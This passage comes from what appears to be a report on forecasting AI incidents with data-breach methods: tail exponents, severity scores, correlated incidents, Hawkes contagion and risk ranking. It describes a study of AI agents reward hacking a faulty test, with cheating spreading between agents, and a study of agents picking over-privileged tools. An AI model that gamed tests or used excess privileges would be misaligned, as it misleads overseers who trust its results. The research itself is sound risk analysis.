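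They estimate that an incident 100 times as large as the biggest of those five years, costing $100 billion to $250 billion, should happen about once in 206 years. This is close to what simple arithmetic gives. The biggest incident in a five-year record happens roughly once in five years, and two tenfold steps at a factor of 6.4 make it

5 × 6.4 × 6.4 = 205 years

With factors of five and seven, the answers would be 125 and 245 years, respectively. This narrow range holds only if the same line continues for two steps beyond the data and the number of victims still tracks the loss.

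Ignoring larger events would be worse. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026), a study of power cuts, extends its Pareto curve past the largest blackout on record to the largest that could occur, because that one has probably not happened yet. The breach model's limit of 200 million came instead from the sizes of past breaches.

### Severity scales for AI incidents

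Breach researchers can compare a breach at a hospital with one at a retailer by the number of records lost. AI incidents have no such common unit. A robotaxi injures a cyclist, a voice clone costs a company money, and a fake video misleads voters.

The nearest substitute is a severity score. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each incident in the AI Incident Database in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten categories follow the Georgetown taxonomy of harms. The other three are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The table shows three of the Georgetown categories, in the wording that MIT FutureTech gave to experts in a forecasting survey. The tracker's current thresholds may differ.

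| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people |
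| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance or global loss of privacy |

The levels are too coarse for forecasting the size of the largest incidents. The breaches at Anthem and Yahoo would both score 4 for privacy, although Yahoo's was almost 40 times as large. A loss of $50 billion falls between levels 4 and 5, so it has no score.

Language models assign the scores. In the version that Mylius described, the model first summarised the incident and listed the reported harms. It then rated the severity in a separate request, using only that list, because commentary in the original reports had caused errors. A mistake of one level matters a great deal because each level of financial loss covers a hundredfold range.

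The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. Several models agreed with the reviewers at least as well as the reviewers agreed with each other, but the reviewers' own agreement was low. Their kappa for severity, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.31. Language models also tend to bunch their ratings in a narrow part of a scale, according to the report, which could hide the extremes. The project plans to rescore the whole database with a new model and new instructions. Forecasters should check a sample scored both ways before comparing scores from before and after that change.

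### Why severity scores can't share one tail

Severity scores are *ordinal*, meaning that level 4 is worse than level 3 but not by any fixed amount. Mylius also doesn't treat the same level as equally bad in different categories.

A tail exponent needs those distances. Suppose 50 incidents reach level 4 or above for financial loss and 10 of them reach level 5, and the numbers for physical harm are the same. In money, the step from the bottom of level 4 to the bottom of level 5 is from $100 million to $100 billion, a factor of 1,000. In deaths it is from about 100 to 1 million, a factor of 10,000. Being five times rarer then gives

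financial loss: α = log 5 ÷ log 1,000 = 0.23

physical harm: α = log 5 ÷ log 10,000 = 0.17

The same scores therefore give different tails for different categories of harm. The levels for harm to democratic norms are descriptions such as "authoritarian takeover", so there is no factor to use. If the categories were pooled, the resulting exponent would not describe any of them.

The scores also need checking before anyone fits a curve to them. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the tracker's data on 1,498 incidents as of June 2026. For direct financial loss, 1,166 incidents scored level 1 and 10 scored level 5. On the scale above, those ten would each have cost at least $100 billion, which is hard to believe. Either the tracker used other thresholds or the model scored the reports wrongly, and ten wrong scores at the top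 level would make any estimate of the tail unreliable.

Giudici and colleagues avoid assuming distances between levels by measuring how unevenly incidents are spread across them. Environmental harm has the highest index, at 0.461. Their formula gives 0.462 when every incident has the same level, so almost all environmental ratings are identical. Almost all are also at the lowest level, since an earlier version of the tracker recorded only one incident with direct environmental damage above negligible. Giudici and colleagues say that a high index doesn't mean greater severity. The index should not replace a tail forecast.

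A finer scale has the same problem. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) scored the factual errors of 21 language models from 0 to 4 in half-point steps, and accepts that a scale with a maximum can't show how a tail behaves beyond it. Reducing the scale to five levels, the number the tracker uses, also changed the ranking of the models by tail shape so much that its correlation with the original ranking was only 0.16.

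### Deaths, money and people affected

A forecaster can fit a tail distribution to the sizes of one kind of incident, measured in one natural unit at a time. Three units are available, and each measures only part of the harm.

Deaths are the easiest measure of an incident's size to define, but most AI incidents cause none, so there is little data to fit. The few large values can also come from technology unlike the kind being forecast. For example, Incident 3 in the AI Incident Database concerns the flight-control software in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. If included, it would dominate the estimated tail for deaths, but it is little help in forecasting deaths from chatbots.

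Money is a good measure of the size of a fraud and makes a severity scale unnecessary. Wei and Heim, for example, cite a $25.6 million scam that used general-purpose AI. But many victims never publish their losses, and losses from an outage or a damaged reputation are harder to add up.

The number of people affected is the closest match to the number of records exposed in a data breach, and for privacy incidents the two are nearly the same. Mengesha and colleagues treat the numbers that their language model extracts from incident records as lower bounds. That is sensible, but the forecaster then needs a statistical model that allows for the possibility that "at least 1,000 people" might mean a million. Treating every lower bound as an exact size would make the tail of the distribution look too light.

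The choice of unit changes the tail even when the events are the same. If the cost of a breach grows as its size to the power b, the exponent for cost is α ÷ b. Wheatley and colleagues cite two estimates of b, 0.76 from moderate breaches and 0.3 from data that include larger ones. With α = 0.37,

0.37 ÷ 0.76 = 0.49

0.37 ÷ 0.3 = 1.2

The average cost is infinite in the first case unless the forecaster sets a maximum, but finite in the second even without one. Edwards and colleagues had the same difficulty when they converted their forecast into money. They estimated three-year costs of $8.9 billion to $179 billion at a flat $201 per record, and $3.9 billion to $19.9 billion using a model in which large breaches cost less per record.

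Both data-breach and AI incident records have missing sizes. According to *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026), over 950 breaches a year had no disclosed size between 2018 and 2021. If most of these were small, leaving them out doesn't affect the estimated tail above a high threshold, but if organisations hide the sizes of their worst breaches, the estimated tail is too light. Analysts can at least see which breach sizes are missing, whereas the MIT tracker's "negligible" level includes AI incidents with no reported harm of a given type, so it mixes small harms with unreported ones. Forecasters collecting AI incident sizes should record "unknown" separately from zero.

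### Why past incidents don't set the limit

The largest breach in Edwards and colleagues' data was the theft of 130 million card numbers from Heartland Payment Systems, disclosed in 2009. They mentioned its age as informal support for their finding that breaches weren't getting bigger. A year after their forecast began, Yahoo announced the first of its breaches, which was almost four times as large. A record that stands for six years is weak evidence of a limit when the distribution of breach sizes has a heavy tail, and even weaker when companies are collecting more data every year.

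Changes in capability and access cause the same problem for forecasting AI incidents. Suppose companies let AI agents make payments of up to $50,000, and the largest loss from a single mistaken payment is $48,000. Fitting a truncated Pareto to these losses would give a clear maximum near $50,000. If the companies then raise the limit to $5 million, the old maximum no longer applies, even if agents make fewer mistakes. A new capability could have a similar effect without any change in permissions, for example if agents learned to break into systems that previously kept them out.

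Wang found something similar on a small scale when he used the errors that models made on easy questions to predict how many severe errors they would make on hard ones. The prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none. The tail had about the same shape on both sets of questions, but errors of every severity were more common on the hard questions, which he could not have learned from the easy ones.

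The better source for a maximum is current exposure: the payment limit, the number of users on one system, or the number of accounts an agent can reach. Forecasters should update it whenever access changes. The breach model shows what such an update does. Raising the maximum from 200 million to 3 billion records, with the same exponent and threshold, has these effects:

| | Maximum 200 million | Maximum 3 billion |
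|---|---|---|
| Chance that a large breach exceeds 10 million | 10% | 13% |
| Mean size of a large breach | 5.7 million | 31 million |

The chance of exceeding a moderate threshold barely changes, while the mean rises more than fivefold. Size forecasts are therefore more dependable when they give the chance of exceeding a stated threshold than when they give an expected loss. Even those chances assume that the exponent stays the same, which it didn't for hacks. Mylius, quoted in TIME, expects many more cyberattacks with significant total losses in the near future, so the tail may also be changing for AI-assisted attacks.

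The number of usable events sets the final limit. For a Pareto tail without a maximum, the standard error of the exponent is about α ÷ √n, where n is the number of independent events above the threshold. Suppose a forecaster has ten AI-enabled frauds above $100,000 and estimates an exponent of 0.5. The standard error is 0.16, so a rough 90 per cent range is 0.24 to 0.76. The chance that the next such fraud exceeds $100 million is then

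1,000^(−0.76) = 0.5%

at one end of the range and

1,000^(−0.24) = 19%

at the other. With 100 frauds, the range would narrow to between about 2 and 6 per cent.

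## Allowing for incidents that share a cause

A hundred frauds narrow the forecast that much only if they are independent. If one gang committed 60 of them with the same voice-cloning tool, those 60 are mostly evidence of how that gang works. Shared causes also make extreme years more likely.

### Why incidents arrive together

Incidents can have a *common component*, such as a supplier or an AI model that many organisations use. The attack on KARTE, for example, led to breaches at about 2,200 Japanese companies. Incidents can also be linked by *contagion*, where one event makes the next more likely, as when malware spreads from a company to its business partners. Finally, incidents can cluster through *common reporting*, when one story leads people to look for others or publish them. The AI Incident Database's entries on Kosovo cluster partly for this reason.

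Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, distinguish between risks that arise from common vulnerabilities and risks that spread by contagion. The distinction is blurred, since they count attacks through suppliers as contagion. They also point out that dependent cyber risks have no simple geographical limit. An insurer can limit its flood losses by covering customers in different areas, but companies on different continents may run the same software.

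A forecaster needs to know which kind of dependence links the incidents. A cluster caused by a shared fault should end when somebody fixes the fault, but contagion can continue until somebody interrupts it. A cluster caused by common reporting may be no guide to how much harm to expect next year.

### How many independent events a record contains

Suppose a forecaster has n incidents and wants to know what share of all incidents are serious. The incidents come in clusters of m, and different clusters are independent. Score each incident 1 if it is serious and 0 if not. Let σ² be the variance of a score and ρ the correlation between two scores in the same cluster. The variance of a cluster's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

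mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

There are n ÷ m clusters, so the average of all n scores has variance

(σ² ÷ n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The average of n independent scores would have variance σ² ÷ n. The clustered record is therefore only as informative as a smaller number of independent incidents, its *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0 this is n, and with ρ = 1 it is the number of clusters. For 300 incidents in clusters of 10 with a correlation of 0.5,

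300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 300 ÷ 5.5 = about 55

If 20 per cent of the 300 incidents are serious, treating all 300 as independent gives a 90 per cent range of 16 to 24 per cent. With an effective sample of 55, the range is 11 to 29 per cent.

Real clusters differ in size, but the formula still works if m is the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen incident belongs to. Suppose 200 of the 300 incidents are unrelated and the other 100 come from one supplier. Then m is (200 × 1 + 100 × 100) ÷ 300 = 34, and the effective sample size is 300 ÷ 17.5, or about 17. If the record links the supplier's incidents, the forecaster would do much better to count them as one event, which leaves 201 independent events.

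How strongly incidents are correlated also depends on what the forecast is about. The KARTE breaches all have the same cause, so they count as a single event in a forecast of causes. They may be more informative about how much data a typical company loses.

### Breaches that coincide

Insurers often describe dependence with a *copula*, a function that links the distributions of separate quantities into a joint one. For monthly losses X at hospitals and Y at retailers,

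P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

where F(x) and G(y) are the chances that each loss stays at or below the given level, and C is the copula. If the losses are independent, C just multiplies the two chances. Other copulas make high losses coincide more often, even if the distribution of each loss stays the same.

The choice of copula matters most for extremes. Suppose two sectors each have a very bad month once in every 100 months, on average. The table shows how often those months coincide. The Gaussian and Gumbel copulas in the table have the same overall rank correlation (a Kendall's tau of 0.5).

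| Copula | Chance in a given month | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01% | 830 years |
| Gaussian | 0.27% | 30 years |
| Gumbel | 0.59% | 14 years |

Eling and Jung (2018), in *Copula approaches for modeling cross-sectional dependence of data breach losses*, applied copulas to 3,327 breaches from 2005 to 2016. They found significant dependence between monthly losses in different industries and from different types of breach. The dependence was asymmetric, meaning that it differed between high losses and low ones. But twelve years contain only 144 months, and the worst 5 per cent are about seven months, which makes it hard to choose between the Gaussian and Gumbel rows of the table. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022), which uses quarterly American losses from 1990 to 2020, also reports significant uncertainty about the dependence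 between industries.

Gouriéroux and Lu (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Nonsymmetric Determinantal Point Processes*, tested whether breaches in different sectors occur in the same week. They divided the Data Breach Chronology into 20 groups, one for each combination of five sectors and four types of breach. For each of 772 weeks from January 2005 to October 2019, they recorded which groups had at least one breach. They modeled the probability of groups appearing together directly, rather than with a copula, and allowed each group's frequency to change gradually over the years.

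Of the 190 pairs of groups, 169 had a positive correlation within the week. The correlations were tiny, and the largest average was 0.073, between lost devices at businesses and lost devices at medical organisations. Even so, dependence raised the variance of the weekly number of affected groups by 33.4 per cent. The effective-sample-size formula shows why. With 20 groups, an average correlation of 0.018 is enough:

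1 + 19 × 0.018 = 1.34

Pairs that shared neither a sector nor a type of breach contributed the most to the increase. Their correlations were the weakest on average, but there were 120 of them.

Shared trends can make two types of incident look much more dependent than they are. Hacks and accidental disclosures at medical organisations had a correlation of 0.45 over the whole period, but within the week their average correlation was at most 0.035. Most of the 0.45 came from long-term changes in how common each type was.

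The weekly result is sound evidence that recorded breaches coincide slightly more often than they would by chance. It's weaker evidence that the breaches themselves coincided, because the older Chronology dated breaches by when they became public, so some busy weeks may only reflect more disclosures. The model improved forecasts only a little. When Gouriéroux and Lu tested a simpler version on weeks not used to fit it, it gave the actual outcomes about 2 per cent more probability than a model without dependence did, and it did better in three of five periods.

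*Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors* (Guo, Zhang and Quan, 2025) found no dependence between different types of incident at the same organisation once its models included the organisation's characteristics. This suggests that some apparent dependence disappears when a forecaster can observe the shared cause, such as weak security. The weekly result concerns different organisations, so the two findings are compatible.

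### The average year and the very bad year

A group of 1,000 companies could average ten serious incidents a year between them in different ways. In one case, each company has an independent 1 per cent chance of an incident each year. In another, the companies' own mistakes cause an average of five incidents a year, and a shared supplier fails in one year out of 20 and causes 100 more.

| | Independent | Shared supplier |
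|---|---|---|
| Expected incidents per year | 10 | 10 |
| Median year | 10 | 5 |
| Chance of 30 or more | Under 1 in a million | 1 in 20 |

The average is the same, but a disastrous year goes from practically impossible to something most people would see several times in a lifetime. Awiszus and colleagues note that insurers particularly need to model dependence when calculating how much capital to hold, because that amount depends on extreme losses.

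A ten-year record has a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing the supplier's failure. In that case it would show about five incidents a year with ordinary Poisson variation, so the forecaster would find no overdispersion, put the average at half its true value and consider 30 incidents impossible. Even a 50-year record would miss the failure 8 per cent of the time.

Modellers sometimes assume how incidents are related instead of estimating it. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) does this for outages at cloud providers because there have been too few to estimate the correlations. It uses plausible values inspired by a Lloyd's report. This is reasonable for testing whether an insurer could survive a bad year, but the model can't be used to estimate how likely such a year is.

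### A few models behind many deployments

Many AI deployments share a component, since three providers account for over 80 per cent of them. Trout and colleagues judge that the risk of many simultaneous losses from AI is currently low, or that insurers can manage it by excluding some losses from their policies, because most deployments are still narrow and the market is young. They expect this to change quickly as companies depend more on a few providers and give AI more important tasks. A record of few claims would be consistent with their view, but the shared-supplier example would also produce such a record until the supplier's first failure.

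Adding more deployments of the same model doesn't remove the problem. If every pair of deployments has correlation ρ, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ. With a correlation of 0.05, a million deployments provide no more information than 20 independent ones.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong.

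| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | If models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. On HELM, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company, and more than 5 points higher when one model's accuracy rose by one standard deviation. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a connection. If the pattern holds for newer models, switching providers will give less independence as models improve.

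The 60 per cent figure is not the ρ in the formula, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong and so doesn't show how often they fail together. Even unrelated models would agree on more than a third of these questions, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The figure also measures wrong answers in a test rather than incidents.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which is closer to actual harm. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were random and independent, 0.75²⁰ of the applicants, or 0.3 per cent, would get no interviews. With the language models, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so error doesn't explain the whole gap. But when the models make the same mistake about an applicant, applying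 to more firms won't help much.

### Attacks that trigger other attacks

Researchers often model contagion over time with a *Hawkes process*, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ φ(t − Tᵢ)

Here λ(t) is the expected rate at time t, λ₀ is the background rate, and the sum runs over all earlier events, which happened at times Tᵢ. The function φ gives the extra rate that an event still causes some time later. A common choice is a jump of size a that fades at rate δ:

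φ(s) = a × e^(−δs)

Each event then directly triggers a ÷ δ others on average. The clusters die out if this number is below 1 and can grow without limit if it is above 1.

Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023), in *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, fitted this model to attacks in 2021 from Hackmageddon, a public list of cyberattacks. They estimated a background rate of 2.70 attacks a day, a jump of 0.918 and a fading rate of 1.505 per day. The effect of an attack therefore halves every 11 hours, and each attack triggers 0.61 others. Counting the attacks that those trigger in turn, the average rate is

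2.70 ÷ (1 − 0.61) = 6.9 attacks a day

They then added a common cause, the publication of new software vulnerabilities. When they used the largest list of vulnerabilities, the estimated number of attacks that each attack triggers fell from 0.61 to 0.36. Much of the apparent contagion could be attackers responding to the same vulnerabilities.

In a simulation where the true number was 0.71, the model estimated 0.69 with the outside events included and 1.04 without them. A forecaster who left out the outside events would have predicted runaway growth in attacks.

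Both versions of the 2021 model give an expected yearly total of about 2,530 attacks. The standard deviation, calculated from the published parameters, is about 130 without the vulnerabilities and 80 with them, compared with 50 for a Poisson model with the same mean. The list has 2,649 attacks for 2022, which is outside the Poisson model's 90 per cent range but inside the ranges of both Hawkes versions. This supports the Hawkes models only mildly, because the count had risen every year since 2018 and growth alone could explain the result.

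Shared reporting can also look like contagion in a Hawkes model. *Multivariate Hawkes process for cyber insurance* found that a delayed effect fits American data breaches better than an immediate one. The delay could occur because attackers need time to reuse a method, or because one company's disclosure leads others to check their own systems.

### Following the connections

Hawkes processes describe only when events happen, while propagation models also describe who affects whom. According to *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026), researchers moved from Poisson models to Hawkes processes and then to epidemic models, which track how many organisations are infected over time.

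Ren and Zhang (2024), in *A novel k-generation propagation model for cyber risk*, use a network shaped like a family tree. An attack weakens with each step and continues down a path only while it is stronger than the next machine's security. The chance that it gets k steps down a given path is the product of the chances at each stage:

P(k steps) = p₀ × p₁ × … × pₖ

where p₀ is the chance that the first machine falls. Suppose each infected machine connects to three others and infects each with a 40 per cent chance. On average it infects 1.2 machines, so the outbreak grows. If better security cuts the chance to 30 per cent, the average is 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks.

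Ren and Zhang's results are theoretical. To estimate these chances from real breaches, a researcher would need to know which organisations were connected and who infected whom, and breach notifications rarely include this information. In an experiment with AI agents, a researcher can record every connection.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that simply returns the answer the test expects. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report that the test was faulty. The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents, most of which used the same OpenAI model.

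When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. When agents could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced the spread but didn't stop it. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw one still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each connected to six neighbours, and planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Nothing was marked as accepted. The share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent.

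The same experiments also had incidents with a common cause. In one experiment, 33 per cent of team agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions that said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, and without it, 4 of 68 team agents did. In an incident record, 133 agents cheating at once because of the same sentence might look like cheating that had spread from one agent to another.

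The experiments establish that seeing a cheat causes more cheating, because Vaid changed what agents saw while keeping the task the same. An incident record can't show this as clearly, since agents that work together usually also share a model, instructions and a task. The exact percentages are less certain. The networks contained 2,292 live agents, but there were only 12 networks, so the effective sample size is well below 2,292. Results also varied between models, so cheating could spread more or less if companies switch models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

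To forecast recorded incidents from these results, one would need several more numbers:

recorded incidents = first cheats × agents that see each one × share that copy it × share of copies that cause harm × reporting propensity

This counts one round of copying and treats each harmful copy as an incident. Vaid measured the share of agents that copy a cheat, using programming problems with a faulty test. He planted the first cheat in most experiments, so they don't show how often one would arise in real use. It's also unclear how long the effect lasts. In the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. But in another experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not.

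Incident records could miss the worst outbreaks of cheating. Cheats spread most easily when an automatic check accepts them, and companies are least likely to notice these cheats.

### Looking for shared causes in a record

Dates can help separate clusters caused by common reporting from those caused by a shared fault or contagion. If 40 incidents enter a database in one month but happened over three years, an editor or a news story probably caused the cluster. If they all happened in the same week, a shared fault or contagion is more likely. This test needs the date each incident happened and the date it was reported, as a run-off triangle does.

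The forecaster can also count incidents by day, week, month and year, and divide the variance of each set of counts by its mean. For Poisson counts, this ratio stays near 1. With short-lived contagion like that in the Hackmageddon model, the ratio rises as the counting interval gets longer, then levels off at intervals of a few weeks. If it is still rising at intervals of a year, a slow change, such as growing use of one model, is the more likely explanation. AI incident records are rarely long enough to calculate the yearly ratio.

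A backtest should leave out whole clusters, because a model fitted to 30 of the 40 incidents caused by one supplier's failure will easily predict the other ten. Refitting the model without the largest cluster is also useful. If removing one supplier's failure changes the forecast by half, the forecast depends mainly on whether something similar happens next year, which is hard to judge from a single past case.

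## Predicting which organisation or system will have an incident

Some breach researchers rank organisations or individual machines by their risk of a future incident. They train a model on those that had an incident and those that didn't, to find which earlier characteristics distinguish the two groups.

### Judging a network from outside

*Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) tested whether an outsider could predict an organisation's security incidents without its cooperation. It used 258 features. Five were signs of poor network management, such as website certificates that browsers don't trust and mail servers that forward email for anyone. These faults don't necessarily let an attacker in, but an organisation that leaves them unfixed may be neglecting its security more generally. Almost all the other features described how many of the organisation's internet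 addresses were on blacklists for spam, phishing or scanning, and how that number changed over time.

The positive cases came from more than 1,000 incident reports in three public collections, covering mid-2013 to the end of 2014. Liu and colleagues left out physical theft and deliberate misuse by insiders. They matched each victim to a registered block of internet addresses and treated the rest of about 2.9 million networks as non-victims. Some matches were rough. For example, the hacked website of Mansfield, Ohio, ran on a hosting company's network, so the city's incident counted against the whole hosting company.

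They trained the model on the earlier half of the incidents and tested it on the later half. For training they drew about as many non-victims as victims, since a model trained on all 2.9 million networks could score almost perfect accuracy by labelling every one safe. They repeated the test with 20 random sets of non-victims and averaged the results.

At one setting, the model flagged 90 per cent of the victims and 10 per cent of the non-victims. At another, it flagged 88 per cent of the victims and 4 per cent of the non-victims. It remained accurate when predicting incidents up to a year ahead instead of one month. How long an organisation's bad periods lasted and how often they returned were more useful for prediction than the amount of malicious activity.

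However, the model predicts reported incidents, and many of the reports concern websites, where anyone can see a defaced page. Liu and colleagues checked the effect of under-reporting by relabelling random victims as non-victims, which made no difference. Random relabelling doesn't cover the more likely problem that incidents at some kinds of organisation are more likely to be reported than incidents at others.

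They also report that, at a threshold of 0.85, the model would have flagged four of the five top breaches of 2014. That count depends on the choice of threshold, which weakens it as evidence. Home Depot scored exactly 0.85, and Target, the one breach the model missed, scored 0.84.

More recently, Guo and colleagues added business data, using 527 features from a commercial data company, including customer reviews. This gave better results than using industry and revenue alone. Their models identified with reasonable accuracy which types of incident an organisation had, but were poor at estimating how many it had in a year.

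### Ranking individual machines

A security company that monitors its clients' computers can see much more than an outsider. Peters and Eian (2026), in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, used data from their employer, the Norwegian company Mnemonic, on 110,924 machines in 23 organisations over 12 weeks. The data contain 952,770 machine-weeks (one machine observed for one week), and about 1,280 of them, or 0.134 per cent, had a security incident.

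The features described each machine's exposure, vulnerabilities, security controls and threats, and whether it had just had an incident. Each week, Peters and Eian trained the model on all earlier weeks and predicted the next one.

They measured the model's performance by the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC). The curve plots the share of machines with incidents that are correctly flagged against the share of machines without incidents that are wrongly flagged, as the threshold for flagging is lowered. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen machine with an incident gets a higher score than a randomly chosen machine without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model averaged 0.90, with weekly values from 0.82 to 0.95.

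The model's average accuracy was 99.87 per cent, but a model that never predicted an incident would have been right about as often.

The best predictor was whether the machine had an incident the week before. If some of those incidents continued into a second week, part of the 0.90 comes from recognising old incidents rather than predicting new ones. Testing the model only on machines with no recent incident would show how much. The labels are also imperfect because they come from analysts' incident cases, not all of which were confirmed break-ins.

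### Why most alarms are false

A model with an AUC of 0.90 can still give mostly false alarms when incidents are rare, because AUC doesn't take their rarity into account. Among 100,000 machines, 134 will have an incident in the coming week. Suppose the threshold catches 80 per cent of these and raises a false alarm on 15 per cent of the other machines, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.90 allows. The model would then give about 107 correct warnings and 15,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 per cent of its warnings would be correct.

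correct alarms = 0.80 × 134 = 107

false alarms = 0.15 × 99,866 = 14,980

share of alarms that are correct = 107 ÷ (107 + 14,980) = 0.7%

More than 99 per cent of the flagged machines would have no incident. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 15 per cent to about 0.1 per cent for half the alarms to be correct.

The study by Liu and colleagues has the same problem. If 1,000 of the 2.9 million networks have a reported incident, a model with a 90 per cent detection rate and a 10 per cent false-positive rate flags 900 victims and about 290,000 other networks.

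Such a ranking can still be useful. A flagged machine in the example is about five times as likely as an average one to have an incident. That may justify installing an update automatically, but not sending an analyst to each of 15,000 machines. A shorter list would also contain a larger share of true cases. Peters and Eian report an average *precision* (the share of alarms that are correct) of 23 per cent across thresholds from strict to lenient, compared with 0.134 per cent for random picks.

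AI incidents could be much rarer. If one agent session in 100,000 causes harm, about one in 19,000 sessions flagged at the same threshold would be harmful.

### Too few developers, too little access to deployments

These models have four requirements, which AI developers and AI agents meet to different degrees.

| Requirement | Breach models | Frontier AI developers | AI agents in use |
|---|---|---|---|
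| Many comparable units | 2.9 million networks or 110,924 machines | A handful | Very many sessions |
| Known cases with and without an incident | Incident reports, plus all other units | A few disclosed incidents | Public lists of incidents, but not of ordinary sessions |
| Features measured before the event | Blacklists, network scans and monitoring data | Some published policies and tests | Permissions and logs, mostly private |
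| A stable link between features and incidents | Mostly, though one of Peters and Eian's test weeks went much worse | Unknown | Doubtful, since models and instructions change often |

There are too few frontier developers for statistical comparison to work. Suppose there are ten, and three have had a serious incident. A researcher compares them on 258 yes-or-no features that are unrelated to safety, each of which applies to three developers. There are 120 ways to choose three developers out of ten, so each feature has a 1 in 120 chance of applying to exactly the three that had incidents. About two of the 258 would match by luck, and the researcher could mistake either for a cause.

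There are enough agent sessions for a statistical model, but probably not at any one company that uses agents. If one session in 100,000 is harmful, it would take about 128 million sessions to collect as many positive cases as Peters and Eian had. A large model provider might have that many. Peters and Eian found that training on all 23 organisations together generally worked better than training on each one separately. They suggest *federated learning*, in which organisations train a shared model without pooling their raw data.

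### Permissions, tools and earlier faults

Security reviews suggest which features to try in a predictive model. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security managers, covers what untrusted content an agent reads, what actions it can take and on whose behalf, and how far the damage could spread. These are sensible questions, but the guide doesn't test whether the answers predict incidents.

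*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 544 simulated tasks, such as changing an employee's manager in a personnel system. Each task came with three standard tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete it. Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool unnecessarily in more than 30 per cent of tasks. They did so more often after standard tools had failed with a temporary error.

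In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the tasks with and without these errors on three small models. The table shows how often each model chose a powerful tool before trying all the standard ones.

| Model | No errors | Each standard tool fails once |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.1% | 63.4% |
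| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 12.9% |

An earlier fault is therefore a strong predictor for two of the models but useless for the third, which often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. A risk model for agents would need to include which AI model each agent runs on. The field of work mattered much less than the choice of model. When tools failed, the average rate across eight models ranged from 24 per cent in healthcare to 32 per cent in media, while the rates for individual models ranged from 1.5 to 63.4 per cent.

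The link between features and behaviour was also fragile. Yang and colleagues measured a rate of 55.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9 per cent on the same tasks. Adding an irrelevant note about response times to the tool descriptions raised DeepSeek-v3.2's rate from 18.6 to 30.7 per cent. A risk model trained on past logs could therefore fail after someone edits a tool description.

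Both experiments measure risky choices rather than harm. An agent that uses an administrator's tool to change the right record has caused no incident, so someone would still have to measure how often such choices lead to incidents.

### Telling a hard task from a failing run

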